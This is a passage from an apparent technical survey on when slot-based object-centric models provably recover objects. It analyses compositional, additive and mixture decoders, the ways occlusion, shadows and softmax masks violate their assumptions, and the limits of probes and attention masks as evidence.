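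A test on Spriteworld images did use the true latents. Models with lower reconstruction error and lower compositional contrast tended to have higher slot identifiability scores. With non-additive decoders, the contrast fell much less, yet the scores stayed fairly high. This is the best evidence in the paper that the method can recover objects without an additive decoder, though it doesn't show whether the mixture is the reason.

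### Combining several views

A single image may not contain enough information about an object. *Identifiable Object Representations under Spatial Ambiguities* (Kori, Toni and Glocker, 2025) gives the example of an object that looks like a cube from two viewpoints but turns out to be a pyramid from a third. Its model, VISA, extends probabilistic slot attention to several views of the same scene, without being given the camera positions.

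VISA estimates a vector for each viewpoint and uses it to transform the view into a common frame. It fits a Gaussian mixture to each transformed view, matches the slots to those of the first view with the Hungarian algorithm, and averages the matched slots. The average uses the mixture weights, so a view in which an object is hidden contributes little to that object's slot.

The theory assumes that every object is visible in at least one of the views. Suppose the first view shows objects 3 and 4, the second shows 1, 3 and 4, and the third shows all four. The three views together satisfy the assumption, but the first two alone don't, because neither shows object 2.

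The 2025 paper uses this assumption and a mixture model to prove recovery up to the same kind of ambiguity as in the 2024 theorem. It calls a model identifiable when different training runs give consistent latent distributions. This definition is also about agreement between models, so the guarantee applies to the true objects only if the scenes fit the model.

### Scenes with exchangeable objects

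Weak injectivity also conflicts with most slot decoders, which produce the same image whatever the order of the slots. An image with K different slots therefore comes from K! codes, a problem that Kori and colleagues leave to future work.

*Object-Centric Architectures Enable Efficient Causal Representation Learning* (Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues, 2023) starts from the problem that identical objects can make the generator non-injective. Suppose a scene contains two identical blue balls at positions p and q. If we list the latents as one vector, (p, q) and (q, p) are different vectors that give the same picture, so no encoder can tell which ball was listed first.

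The encoder must also be discontinuous. If four identical balls sit at the corners of a square and the picture slowly rotates by 90 degrees, the final image is the same as the first, so the encoder must output the same code for both. But if the first part of the code follows one ball continuously, it ends at a different corner from the one where it started. At some point during the rotation, the parts of the code must therefore jump from one ball to another. An ordinary network that outputs one fixed vector is continuous and can't make such a jump.

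The jumps are a particular problem for methods that learn by comparing an image with a slightly changed version of it. If the code reorders the balls between the two images, most of its entries can change even though only one ball has moved.

### Learning properties from single changes

Mansouri and colleagues extend a method of this kind, which Ahuja and colleagues published in 2022. The training data are pairs of images x = g(z) and x′ = g(z + δ), where g is the generator and δ changes a single latent variable. Training looks for an encoder f such that

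f(x) + δ = f(x′)

If g is injective and the changes include at least one for each latent variable, then under some technical conditions f recovers every latent up to order, scale and shift.

A given change must always have the same effect on the code. For example, raising the red ball by one unit must add the same amount to the code wherever the balls are. The derivatives of the code with respect to the true latents are then the same before and after the change. A technical condition rules out derivatives that vary periodically, so they must be constant and the code must be an affine function of the latents. Each change must also affect only one entry of the code. This excludes the 45-degree rotation, in which moving one ball changes both entries.

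To apply this to exchangeable objects, Mansouri and colleagues first divide the image into slots. They use SA-MESH, a variant of Slot Attention that assigns features to slots more sharply and can represent the necessary jumps. A small network turns each slot into a short list of properties ẑ. The training loss then adds two terms: the reconstruction error and the smallest value of

‖ẑ′ⱼ − (ẑᵢ + δ)‖²

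over all pairs of a slot i in the first image and a slot j in the second. The minimum selects the pair of slots that best fits the change, so the model doesn't need to know in advance which object changed.

With d properties per object and k objects, an encoder that outputs a single vector needs kd kinds of change. The slot model needs only d, because the same network processes every slot and what it learns from a change to one object applies to all of them. For four objects with five properties each, the single-vector encoder would need 20 kinds of change and the slot model would need five.

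The guarantee is stronger than slot identifiability because the properties within each slot are also separated, and a given property is in the same place in every slot, with the same scale and shift. But the proof assumes that the image has already been divided correctly into objects. Mansouri and colleagues assume that objects occupy separate pixels and rely on results from Brady and colleagues and from Lachapelle and colleagues for that division. The guarantee therefore still needs conditions on the generator in addition to the observed changes.

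The experiments tested the method on simple flat shapes. The model was given the information that each change affected one property of one object, but not the size of the change. The table shows the mean correlation coefficient between the true and recovered values of five properties: the two coordinates, colour, size and rotation.

| Encoder | Position, 2 objects | Position, 4 objects | Five properties, 2 objects | Five properties, 4 objects |
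|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single vector, exchangeable objects | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Single vector, distinguishable objects | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Slots trained only on reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Slots trained on changes | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The first two rows differ mainly in whether each object has an identifying feature, such as its own colour, so they isolate the effect of exchangeability well. The paper gives 1/k as the maximum score for exchangeable objects, but scores with five properties were slightly higher.

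The third row shows the principal components of ordinary slots, the directions in which the slots vary most. These already recovered position perfectly, so the paired images did not improve the recovery of position. Mansouri and colleagues suggest this is because Slot Attention was given position information. They also note that the objects' properties varied independently and uniformly, which makes principal components more likely to line up with those properties.

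The changes helped more on rendered 3D scenes. With five properties, the method scored 0.89 to 0.92, compared with 0.64 to 0.78 for principal components. These scenes had at most four objects on a plain background, and the reconstruction-only model was trained once per setting.

### Attributes as parts of a slot

Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026), in *LINSLOT*, try to separate an object's properties without paired images. They assume that a slot is a sum with one part for each attribute, such as colour or shape:

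s = f₁(c₁) + … + f_M(c_M) + b + noise

Here the vector cⱼ, called a block, describes attribute j, and b is a constant. Each block follows its own Gaussian mixture, with one component for each typical value, such as red or blue. All objects share these mixtures, and an object's attributes are independent. The model therefore doesn't fit a collection in which most bananas are yellow and most strawberries are red.

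Gandhi and colleagues' theorem states that the slots determine the blocks, up to order and shift, under three conditions. Each fⱼ must be piecewise affine. The blocks together must have no more dimensions than the slot. If Kⱼ is the number of components for attribute j, no Kᵢ may equal the product K_u K_w for two other attributes. The theorem takes the slots as given, so it can't show that they correspond to objects. They leave a guarantee for the whole model to future work.

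The proof applies the results of Kivva and colleagues to all the blocks of a slot at once, which shows that two models can differ only in the order, scale and shift of the individual numbers. Counting components then shows that the reordering can't combine numbers from different blocks. If colour has eight components and shape has three, a block that combined them would need 24, but under the third condition no attribute has 24.

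This count assumes that part of a block has as many distinct components as the whole block, which needn't be true. For example, two blocks might each hold two numbers and have four equally likely components with the same spread, centred on the corners of a square. Each number alone then has only two distinct components. If the blocks exchange their second numbers, each new block again has four components at the corners of a square, and the new blocks are still independent. With linear fⱼ, the slots are the same and all the conditions hold, but both new blocks mix the original attributes. To exclude this, the theorem would need an assumption something like irreducibility for attributes.

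The assumption that slots are sums is easier to test. If it holds, changing an object from red to blue should move its slot in the same direction whether the object is a cube or a cylinder. Gandhi and colleagues estimated the direction of the same change from two different objects and computed the cosine of the angle between the estimates, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

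| Dataset and slot model | Same change | Different changes |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Easy, Slot Attention | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| CLEVR-Hard, Slot Attention | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| CLEVR-Tex, Slot Diffusion | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| MOVi-C, CODA | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The slots have some additive structure, even though none of these models was trained for it. But a cosine of 0.66 corresponds to an angle of about 49 degrees, so either the sum is a rough approximation or the noise is large. The effect was much weaker on MOVi-C, which shows more realistic objects on natural backgrounds. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to slots that split or merged objects.

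Gandhi and colleagues first train a slot model and then add a second attention module, in which blocks compete for parts of each slot. On CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard, these blocks separated attributes better than those of the earlier methods they tested, and the results varied less between seeds. They take the low variation as a sign that the identifiability analysis is effective.

The theorem can't explain this result because the trained models break its second condition. They use 8 or 16 blocks of 192 numbers each, for a total of 1,536 or 3,072, while a slot has only 192. The training procedure also matters, since in one set of tests, training everything in a single phase lowered the score for separating attributes from 0.97 to 0.85.

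### Comparing the demands on the data

The table compares these assumptions with those of the compositional theorem.

| Approach | Images | Distribution of scenes | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional generator | each pixel depends on one object | every combination possible | irreducible objects |
| Mixture of slots | piecewise affine, weakly injective generator | Gaussian mixture | a way to exclude maps that mix slots |
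| Single changes | objects on separate pixels | changes to every property | paired images |
| Sums of attributes | no condition, since slots are given | independent attributes, each a Gaussian mixture | correct slots |

Only the mixture approach does not restrict which objects can influence a pixel, and only the method based on single changes handles exchangeable objects explicitly. Paired images are easy to render but harder to collect from real scenes. When a ball rolls, its position, shadow and apparent size can all change at once, and any camera movement changes every object's position in the image. Mansouri and colleagues describe a more general matching procedure for changes to several properties, but their main experiments change one at a time.

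Assumptions about the distribution also make recovery depend on how the images were collected. In the earlier example with coloured balls, the mixture rules out the rotated heights if their variances are 1 and 4. It does not rule them out in a second collection where both variances are 1, although the balls and the camera are the same. Compositionality rules them out in both collections.

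## Where the assumptions fail in real scenes

Compositionality and additivity restrict how objects can affect one another in an image, regardless of how the images were collected. In a photograph of a kitchen table, a cup might hide part of a plate, cast a shadow on the tablecloth and be reflected in a kettle. Additivity rules out most of these interactions, and compositionality rules out more.

### Four scenes at one pixel

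Occlusion is the most common violation, and a single pixel is enough to show it. Let the front object be in position a or a′, and let the back object be in state b or b′. If the image is additive, the identity given earlier for two balls becomes

f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′) = 0

Suppose the front object has brightness c and covers the pixel when in state a but not when in state a′. The back object has brightness 1 in state b and 0 in state b′.

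| Front object | Back object bright | Back object dark |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the pixel | c | c |
| Elsewhere | 1 | 0 |

The sum is c − 1 − c + 0 = −1 for any colour c of the front object. The back object doesn't have to change brightness, because a white ball on a black background gives the same numbers if it is at the pixel in state b and somewhere else in state b′.

Lachapelle and colleagues explain the failure with two images in which object A stays in place and object B covers part of it in only one. A's slot is the same in both images, but some of A's pixels disappear, and an additive decoder can't remove them unless B's picture contains negative values that cancel A's colour. Two images don't rule this out, but the four scenes do, because B's picture would have to subtract 1 when A is bright and 0 when A is dark, and it can't depend on A.

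Applying an invertible function σ to the pixels doesn't make opaque objects additive, because the sum becomes σ(0) − σ(1), which isn't zero. The logarithm that makes coloured filters additive therefore doesn't work here. An additive decoder can't approximate the images closely either. Its four values must satisfy the equation, but the true values miss it by 1, so the decoder must be wrong by at least 0.25 in at least one of the scenes.

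### Soft edges have no finite order

*Interaction Asymmetry* allows interactions that additivity forbids, so perhaps a higher order would cover occlusion. To apply the definition, we need derivatives, and so an edge that is slightly blurred:

x = α(z₁)c₁ + (1 − α(z₁))c₂(z₂)

Here α is the share of the pixel that the front object covers, c₁ is the front object's colour, and c₂ is the colour of whatever lies behind. Differentiate p times with respect to z₁ and q times with respect to z₂, with both p and q at least 1. The first term doesn't contain z₂, so it drops out and leaves

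−α⁽ᵖ⁾(z₁) · c₂⁽�q⁾(z₂)

where the raised p and q count derivatives. For the interaction to have order n, this must be zero for all scenes whenever p + q = n + 1. Take p = n and q = 1. If the back object can change the pixel at all, c₂′ isn't always zero, so the nth derivative of α must be zero everywhere, which makes α a polynomial. But α is 0 while the front object is far away, rises as the edge crosses the pixel, and then stays at 1. A polynomial that is constant over any interval is constant everywhere. Soft occlusion therefore has no finite order.

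The one exception is when the edge lies inside the same pixel in every scene and the coverage t grows linearly. The pixel's brightness is then tc₁ + (1 − t)b, where b is the brightness behind, and the order is 2. In this case the front object can move only by less than one pixel.

A polynomial could still approximate α, but its degree would have to be high. Suppose the front object can move across a 64-pixel image and its edge is one pixel wide. By Bernstein's inequality, a classical bound on how steep a polynomial can be, a polynomial that stays between 0 and 1 and rises from one to the other within a pixel in the middle of the range needs a degree of at least 64. Interaction asymmetry would then require the variables within every object to interact in still more complex ways, in every scene. Brady and colleagues proved their theorem only up to order 2, and they describe the generators at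 orders 0 and 1 as limited to things like "non-occluding objects".

### Hard edges

If edges are perfectly sharp, every pixel shows exactly one object. "Dead leaves" models produce such pictures by layering opaque shapes, and Brady and colleagues (2023) describe these models as closely related to compositional generators. In almost every scene, each pixel then responds to at most one object. The exceptions are scenes in which an edge is just crossing a pixel, where the pixel's value jumps and has no derivative. So compositionality holds wherever the derivatives exist, but the generator is no longer smooth.

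It is tempting to treat these jumps as a technicality, but they contain the information the proof needs. When an evenly coloured ball with a sharp rim moves slightly, no pixel changes until the rim crosses one. Its derivative with respect to height is therefore zero wherever it exists, and the proof can't use ranks to locate the ball. Blurring the rim brings the derivatives back:

∂x/∂z₁ = α′(c₁ − c₂) and ∂x/∂z₂ = (1 − α)c₂′

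A pixel on the border between two objects usually depends on both of them. Brady and colleagues say this is why their theory doesn't yet fully cover occlusion.

The violation involves few pixels. If two discs with a radius of 10 pixels have their centres 10 pixels apart, the front disc's edge runs across the back disc for about 21 pixels, out of 4,096 in a 64 by 64 image. But the theorem does not allow for even a few bad pixels.

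Layering also requires a variable that specifies which object is in front. When two flat shapes don't overlap, changing that variable doesn't change the image, so the generator isn't invertible in those scenes.

### Objects out of sight

Put a small ball behind a large box. Every position in which the box hides the ball completely gives the same image, so f(z) = f(z′) for two different scenes, and therefore

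ĝ(f(z)) = ĝ(f(z′))

for any encoder ĝ. Slot identifiability requires the ball's slot to be an invertible function of the ball's properties, so the slot would have to differ between the two scenes. This rules out recovery from a single image by any method, including methods that no one has invented yet. Some information disappears before the object does. If one end of a bar is behind the box, the image doesn't determine the bar's length.

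We could leave such scenes out of the support and ask for recovery only when every object is visible. But the 2023 theorem would then no longer apply, because it requires all combinations of latent values. The extension by Wiedemer and colleagues would also fail, because it requires a convex support, and the straight line from a ball on the left of the box to a ball on the right passes behind the box. The support conditions in *Interaction Asymmetry* would still hold, because the ball can go around the box. The global theorem of Matthes and colleagues would not apply, because it requires every loop in the support to shrink to a point, and a loop in which the ball circles the box can't shrink without passing behind it.

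A second camera may see the ball, which is the idea behind the multi-view model VISA. Video can help too, even with one camera.

### What video can add

Earlier frames show what the hidden object looks like, and its motion limits where it can be. If a ball always rolls at constant speed, the frames before and after it passes behind the box determine its position at every moment in between, but not if it can stop or turn around while out of sight. A recovery theorem for whole clips would therefore need an assumption about motion as well as assumptions about how objects become pixels.

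Ordinary slot models don't make good use of the extra frames. In each frame, Slot Attention updates a slot with a weighted mean of the image features, after rescaling the weights to sum to one. Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026) point out in *iSEE* that a hidden object's slot may receive only a tiny share of every feature, but the rescaling still produces a full-strength update. New content from the object's old location then overwrites the slot, which can end up following the object in front or some other object. A slot also stores appearance and position in one vector, so a bad update damages both.

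iSEE changes the model in three ways:

- Each slot has 60 numbers for appearance and 4 for position, with separate updates.
- The model compares the attention a slot receives near its last location with the most it has received there earlier in the clip. If the ratio falls below a threshold, the model freezes the slot's appearance until enough attention returns.
- Meanwhile, a component called the walker keeps updating the position by following the image content at the place where the object disappeared. Its only training signal is where the object reappears.

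iSEE is trained without labels. Paudel and colleagues tested it on LA-CATER, a set of rendered videos in which objects pass behind one another and cones cover a target object and sometimes carry it away. With a static camera, the target returned to its own slot after 86 per cent of occlusions, compared with 32 per cent for SlotContrast. Of the 195 occlusions, 183 had a reappearance that could be scored, so chance can't explain the gap. While the target was hidden, iSEE located it nearly as well as RAM, a tracker trained with labels, scoring 4.1 points lower in mean average precision.

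These scores measure identity and location, not whether the slot holds all of the object's properties and nothing else. iSEE also has no identifiability theorem, and it assumes that an object looks the same when it reappears. An object that turns around behind the box would violate that assumption, and a model trained only on the visible frames could not learn when it turned.

### Glass, shadows and mirrors

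The test with four scenes also works for weaker effects. Suppose a sheet of tinted glass blocks a share t of the light behind it and adds tc of its own. The four values are tc + (1 − t), 1, tc and 0, which give

tc + (1 − t) − 1 − tc + 0 = −t

An opaque object has t = 1, while a pane that blocks a tenth of the light departs from additivity by only 0.1. If the pane only absorbs light, as a coloured filter does, taking logarithms restores additivity. But if it also reflects a lamp, the reflected light adds to the transmitted light, and the whole image is not additive on either the original or the logarithmic scale.

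A shadow on a fixed floor causes no problem by itself, because it becomes part of the picture of the object that casts it. But if two objects block the same lamp, their shadows interact where they overlap. Suppose a shadow leaves a fraction s of the floor's brightness. A spot in both shadows is no darker than a spot in one, so the brightness with both objects, minus the brightness with each object alone, plus the brightness with neither, is s − s − s + 1 = 1 − s, or 0.7 for a shadow that leaves 30 per cent. If the two objects block different lamps, the lost light adds up and the sum is zero. A shadow that falls on another movable object also creates an interaction, because it multiplies that object's brightness.

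Brady and colleagues list reflection and translucency as violations of compositionality, because they make one pixel depend on several slots. A mirror can still help with invertibility. If it shows a ball hidden behind a box, the image determines the ball's position, although the pixels in the mirror depend on both the ball and the mirror.

### Decoders with softmax masks

Mixture decoders can draw occlusion, and they can do so because they aren't additive. With two slots, the softmax gives slot 1 the share

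m = L(s₁ − s₂), where L(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

and the pixel is mμ₁ + (1 − m)μ₂. Each score s and colour μ comes from one slot. Let the front object's score be 10 where it covers the pixel and −10 elsewhere, and let the back object's score be 0. The four scenes then give almost exactly −1, as occlusion requires.

Lachapelle and colleagues say masked decoders are not additive because the masks are normalised. They suggest that additive decoders are similar enough to masked ones to be informative, and call for work on masked decoders. Their theorem doesn't apply to most of the models it is meant to explain. The other theorems about the generator don't apply either, because a softmax mask weight is never exactly zero and has no finite interaction order.

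Masks can also permit wrong answers in scenes without any occlusion. Picture two tubes of red liquid side by side, with levels z₁ and z₂. The pixel at height i has brightness L(k(z₁ − i)) in the left tube and L(k(z₂ − i)) in the right one, where a large k means a sharp surface. This generator meets every condition of the 2023 theorem. Now take the code rotated by 45 degrees, for which z₁ = (ẑ₁ − ẑ₂)/√2 and z₂ = (ẑ₁ + ẑ₂)/√2, and use the following decoder:

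| Pixel | Slot 1: colour, score | Slot 2: colour, score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left tube | 1, k(ẑ₁/√2 − i) | 0, kẑ₂/√2 | L(k(z₁ − i)) |
| Right tube | 1, k(ẑ₁/√2 − i) | 0, −kẑ₂/√2 | L(k(z₂ − i)) |

The softmax subtracts one score from the other, which undoes the rotation. The slots have the right size and the reconstruction is perfect, but each slot mixes the two levels. Using one network for both slots doesn't prevent this if the levels have a limited range, because adding 10 to ẑ₂ keeps the two slots' values apart and lets the network treat them differently. Requiring sharp masks doesn't prevent it either, because a large k makes nearly every mask value close to 0 or 1.

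The compositional contrast would detect this decoder, since every pixel responds to both slots, but standard training doesn't include the contrast. The example shows that a masked decoder and perfect reconstruction aren't enough to guarantee recovery. I built it by hand, so it doesn't show that training would ever find such a solution.

### An unknown number of objects

The theorems assume that the number of objects is fixed in advance. In practice, the number varies from image to image, and Lachapelle and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover this.

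If a model represents a missing object as an object with zero brightness, the object's position has no effect on the image, so infinitely many codes give the same picture, just as when the box hides the ball. Applying a theorem separately to the images with two objects and the images with three guarantees recovery within each group, but a slot might store height in centimetres in one group and in inches in the other. Comparing slots across the groups would then give wrong answers.

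Spare slots cause a different failure. Suppose an image shows one ball and the model has two slots. Both slots can store the ball's height, with one drawing the left half of the ball and the other the right half. Each pixel then depends on only one slot and the reconstruction is perfect, but the model has split an irreducible object in two. The proof of the 2023 theorem rules this out because a code of the correct size has no room to store the height twice, but a spare slot adds that room.

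Spare numbers within a slot have the opposite effect, letting one slot hold several objects, as the four-pixel example showed. But practical models deliberately break the premise of equal sizes because, as Brady and colleagues note in *Interaction Asymmetry*, the true size is usually unknown and larger codes help models scale.

When a model reconstructs features instead of pixels, a scene can be compositional in its pixels but not in its features. In a Vision Transformer, each patch's features depend on all the other patches, so moving one object can change features across the whole image. Brady and colleagues see an advantage in reconstructing features, because a model that must reproduce every pixel may use much of its code for the background. They leave open whether the theory extends to feature reconstruction, where exact invertibility may not be necessary.

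### When the premises nearly hold

No real dataset satisfies these conditions exactly, so it matters in practice whether a small violation leads to a small error. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) shows that it doesn't always. The result concerns families of generators flexible enough to approximate any continuous invertible function, such as polynomials or the piecewise affine decoders in the mixture theorem. Such a family contains close approximations of every wrong solution.

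Buchholz and Schölkopf demonstrated the problem with two Gaussian latents and a piecewise linear generator. The generator approximated a rotation whose angle depends on the distance from the centre, which leaves a round Gaussian distribution unchanged. In theory, the data determine this generator up to a linear map. But when they started a variational autoencoder at the true solution, training moved it to a plain rotation of the data.

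Additive generators don't have this weakness. The four scenes show that they can't approximate occlusion, and the same argument applies to any other interaction that fails the test. Generators of any one fixed order are limited in a similar way. But the finite orders together include every polynomial, so they can approximate any continuous generator over a limited range. Raising the order until it covers occlusion therefore brings the theory closer to the brittle case.

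Avoiding one weakness doesn't make a theorem robust. The additive proof does suggest what a robust version might look like. Suppose the generator is additive and the reconstruction is perfect, but the learned decoder is slightly non-additive. Let e be the list of its mixed second derivatives, with one entry per pixel value. The equation in the proof then has e on the right instead of zero. If W is the matrix whose columns are the four lists of derivatives, and s is its smallest singular value (a measure of how far the lists are from being dependent), then

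|∂₁v₁ · ∂₂v₁| ≤ ‖e‖/s

Here v₁ is the first true latent as a function of the learned code. If ‖e‖/s is 0.01 and v₁ changes at rate 1 with one learned number, it changes at a rate of at most 0.01 with the other. So a small violation leads to a small error near a given scene, provided the second derivatives are small.

Occlusion doesn't meet that proviso. If the latents are the front disc's position and the back disc's brightness, each of the 21 border pixels can have a mixed derivative of up to 1, so ‖e‖ can reach √21, or about 4.6. The vector of first derivatives for a moving disc of that size and unit contrast has a length of about 5.6, and s can't exceed that. The bound is then about 0.8 or more, which permits severe mixing even though the violation affects only half a per cent of the pixels.

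Buchholz and Schölkopf prove a positive result for a different class of generators, those close to a local isometry. A local isometry preserves small distances, so small changes of equal size in the latents produce changes of equal size in the image. If the latents are also independent and non-Gaussian, the data determine each of them up to order, sign and a small error. The theorem isn't about slots, but it is relevant to the simplest example, in which two balls move up and down in separate columns. Once we rescale the heights, this generator is nearly a local isometry, because each ball changes the image at the same rate wherever it is, and the balls change different pixels.

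The isometry result doesn't extend to slots in general. It requires independent latents, but objects often depend on one another. Differences in size also break the isometry, because moving a large ball changes more pixels than moving a small one. The measure of distance from an isometry includes the derivatives of the inverse, which grow without limit as a ball disappears behind a box.

The second result, from Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, concerns noise. In their example of a chest X-ray, the disease affects the image, but it may also affect how deeply the patient breathes in, which changes many parts of the image at once. These parts then remain dependent even among patients in the same state of disease, which violates an assumption of earlier theorems. Li and colleagues prove that if the violation is small enough,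 the data still determine the latent vector up to an invertible map. If it is larger, they bound the error by a quantity that grows with the violation.

This doesn't cover slots either, because an invertible map of the whole latent vector can mix objects. The rotated code for the two balls would count as a perfect recovery. Li and colleagues do separate individual latents when the violation is small, but only by also assuming independence and sparsity. They leave an approximate version of that result to future work.

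### The conditions as idealisations

Brady and colleagues accept that practical scenes will violate their conditions to varying degrees, but argue that the conditions still capture the essence of the problem and that the theory has "predictive power" for models outside its scope. Their evidence comes from MONet, Slot Attention and an additive autoencoder, all with slots larger than the theorem allows. Models with lower reconstruction error and lower compositional contrast tended to separate the objects better.

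I find this reply reasonable for some of the violations. On CLEVR6, the separate-slot decoder separated the objects well even though it couldn't draw the reflections, so weak effects at a few pixels evidently don't have to ruin the separation. The evidence from the three models is narrower, because their images showed flat shapes that rarely cover one another, and the experiment therefore mostly tested oversized slots. Better training, rather than the low contrast, might also explain why a model does well on all three measures.

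Buchholz and Schölkopf say that an identifiability result can matter for applications only if it still holds approximately when its assumptions are mildly violated. No one has proved this for slot models. A correlation across trained models can partly make up for the missing proof when the violation is a matter of degree, as with tinted glass or a faint reflection. It can't when an object is completely hidden, because the image contains no information about where the object is.

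## What can be concluded from the slots of a trained model

Under the definition of slot identifiability, a slot represents an object if it contains all the object's properties and stays the same when anything else in the scene changes. If a slot model trained on pictures of a kitchen table draws a cup from slot 3, that drawing doesn't establish either condition. A theorem could, but only if its premises hold for this model and these pictures.

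### Checking the premises without labels

The theorems make assumptions about the generator, which nobody can inspect for a photograph. But someone who can move the objects can partially test these assumptions with a fixed camera. They can photograph a cup and a plate in two positions each, in all four combinations, and compute f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′) at each pixel, where f(a, b) is the photograph with the cup at a and the plate at b. A value clearly different from zero rules out an additive generator, and therefore also a smooth compositional one. Nobody has to measure the positions. A value near zero in four photographs doesn't confirm the assumptions for all scenes.

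Irreducibility can be tested on the trained decoder, without access to the generator. The 2023 theorem of Brady and colleagues requires both the generator and the decoder to be invertible and compositional, but only the generator to be irreducible. The same conclusion holds if their roles are exchanged, so an irreducible decoder is enough. For a slot with M numbers in a given scene, the test starts with M linearly independent rows from the slot's part of the decoder's Jacobian. Every other row is a weighted sum of these M rows and is linked to those with nonzero weights. The slot is irreducible if the links join all the rows into one network. For the pixels (a, b, a + b), the third row joins the other two, so the slot is irreducible. For (a, 2a, b, 3b), the rows form two separate pairs, so it is not. In a trained decoder, small errors make almost every weight nonzero, so the result depends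 on how small a weight must be to count as zero.

No test on images can show that the true generator is compositional. For example, every image of the two balls would also fit a description whose variables are their average height and the gap between them. The theorem implies that all compositional and irreducible descriptions of the same images agree, up to the order and recoding of the slots, but we still have to assume that the true description is one of them.

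The condition on the decoder is the easiest to check, because the researcher has the decoder. Additivity is visible in the architecture, and compositionality can be checked by computing the compositional contrast at the codes of held-out images. Common slot models fail both conditions because their architecture blends the slots with a softmax.

Training must also reach the exact optimum. Reconstruction error is easy to measure without labels, but it is never zero, and the average can be small even when the model fails badly. If a model leaves out a white 3 by 3 pixel object on a black 64 by 64 image, the mean squared error is only 9/4,096, or about 0.002. The largest errors are therefore worth checking as well as the mean.

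The slot sizes must match the true sizes, which are usually unknown. Estimating the number of independent ways the images vary gives the total number of latent variables, but not how many belong to each object.

Finally, the theorem must apply to the scene in question. With an additive decoder, single images that combine familiar objects in new ways can be checked. Suppose the model has recovered the slots in training, so its decoder renders new combinations correctly. If the decoder reconstructs a new image from the encoder's code, and every slot value in that code also occurred in training, the code must be correct. This holds as long as different combinations give different images, so it fails when one object hides another. A poor reconstruction is a sign that the encoder has failed. Training may not prevent such failures, since Brady and colleagues report in *Interaction Asymmetry* that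 the consistency loss of Wiedemer and colleagues was ineffective for images with more than two objects.

Training the model several times tests all the premises together. If they hold, any two runs must agree up to the order of the slots and a recoding of each slot, so disagreement shows that at least one premise is false. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two runs with the same architecture can be wrong in the same way.

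### The test on MONet and Slot Attention

In their main test on existing models, Brady and colleagues examined whether lower reconstruction error and lower contrast accompany better recovery when the premises don't hold exactly. They generated 100,000 images with Spriteworld, each showing two to four flat shapes, and kept 10,000 for evaluation. Every object had a size, a colour, two coordinates and one of several shapes, all drawn independently. Some objects partly covered others.

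They trained MONet, Slot Attention and an autoencoder that they call additive, each with 5 to 12 random seeds. All the models had four slots of 16 numbers, so the code held 64 numbers for scenes with at most 20 properties. The additive autoencoder multiplied each slot's picture by a mask normalised across slots, so it wasn't additive in Lachapelle and colleagues' sense.

Models with lower reconstruction error and lower contrast tended to have higher slot identifiability scores. The contrast also fell during training in all three kinds of model, although none of their losses included it. Something in the architectures or the training seems to make the decoders more compositional, but the experiment doesn't show what.

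S₁, the part of the score that measures how well each slot predicts its own object, tended to rise as the two losses, reconstruction error and contrast, fell. S₂, which measures how much a slot reveals about a second object, was less closely related to both losses and stayed above zero in every kind of model, even where S₁ was high. Neither dependence between objects nor the matching of slots to objects can explain the nonzero S₂, because the objects were independent and the score corrects for the matching. The two losses are therefore a better guide to whether a slot contains its object than to whether it contains only that object.

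Brady and colleagues' explanation that the decoders ignore this extra information is plausible, since training for reconstruction doesn't penalize information that leaves the reconstruction unchanged. One could test it by finding the direction in a slot that predicts the other object, moving the slot along that direction, and checking whether the picture changes. The decoder may use some of the extra information. For instance, a slot that draws a partly covered shape might store where the other shape's edge lies.

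The correlation comes from only three architectures and one simple dataset, and better training could still explain it.

### When a probe succeeds on the wrong slot

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from a slot. If it succeeds, the slot contains information about that property, but the decoder may not use it. Suppose the decoder draws the cup from slot 1, and slot 1 also stores the plate's position in a number the decoder doesn't use. A probe for the plate's position will succeed on slot 1, but slot 1 doesn't represent the plate, because changing that number wouldn't move the plate in the decoded picture.

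A probe can also succeed without leakage if two objects are correlated. This is likely to matter in robotics, where a tool tends to stay close to the object it pushes.

Probes are sometimes not meant to distinguish between slots. In *GOLeWM*, Donninelli and Panizon (2026) trained linear probes on a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. On PushT, a task in which a pusher moves a T-shaped block, probes on all the slots joined together predicted positions better than probes on the other models they compared. This shows that the code contains the positions, but not that each slot holds one object. The rotated code for the two balls would get a perfect score on the same test, because a linear probe can undo the rotation.

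*Slot Machines* (2026) found something similar in language models. It uses "slot" for a part of a network's internal activity that describes one character or object in a text. The study found that the activity at a single word can describe both the current character and the previous one, and that what a probe can read there differs from what the model uses.

Attention masks show where in the image a slot gets its input. *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026) relies on them to explain why slots help a robot that learns by imitation. Its encoder compresses 196 image patches into seven slots. In one example, a single slot takes 122 patches, mostly table, while smaller slots cover the cube and the goal marker. The paper argues that competition for patches stops any slot from taking in the whole image. But if a Vision Transformer produced the patch features, a patch on the cube can already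 carry information about the goal marker, so a mask that covers only the cube doesn't show that the slot contains information only about the cube.

The three tools answer different questions:

| Tool | What it reveals | What it can miss | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | which features the slot took in | what those features contain | a model with attention |
| Decoder Jacobian | which pixels a small change to the slot would alter | information the decoder ignores | a differentiable decoder |
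| Probe | what someone can compute from the slot | whether the model uses it, and whether it comes from a correlated object | true values of the property |

Moving one object at a time gives a more direct test of leakage. If only the plate moves between two images, any change in the cup's slot is leakage, however strongly the two positions are correlated in the training data. The tester needs to know only that nothing else moved, not where the plate is. With Slot Attention, the slots must start from the same random values for both images, because different starting values alone could change the slots.

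### Slots compared with dense features

Many researchers care less about whether a slot matches an object than about whether slots help with a task. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing slots with dense features, which give one vector for each image patch. The dense features came from DINOv1 and DINOv2, two large vision networks pretrained without labels. Four slot methods compressed the same kinds of features into slots, typically seven.

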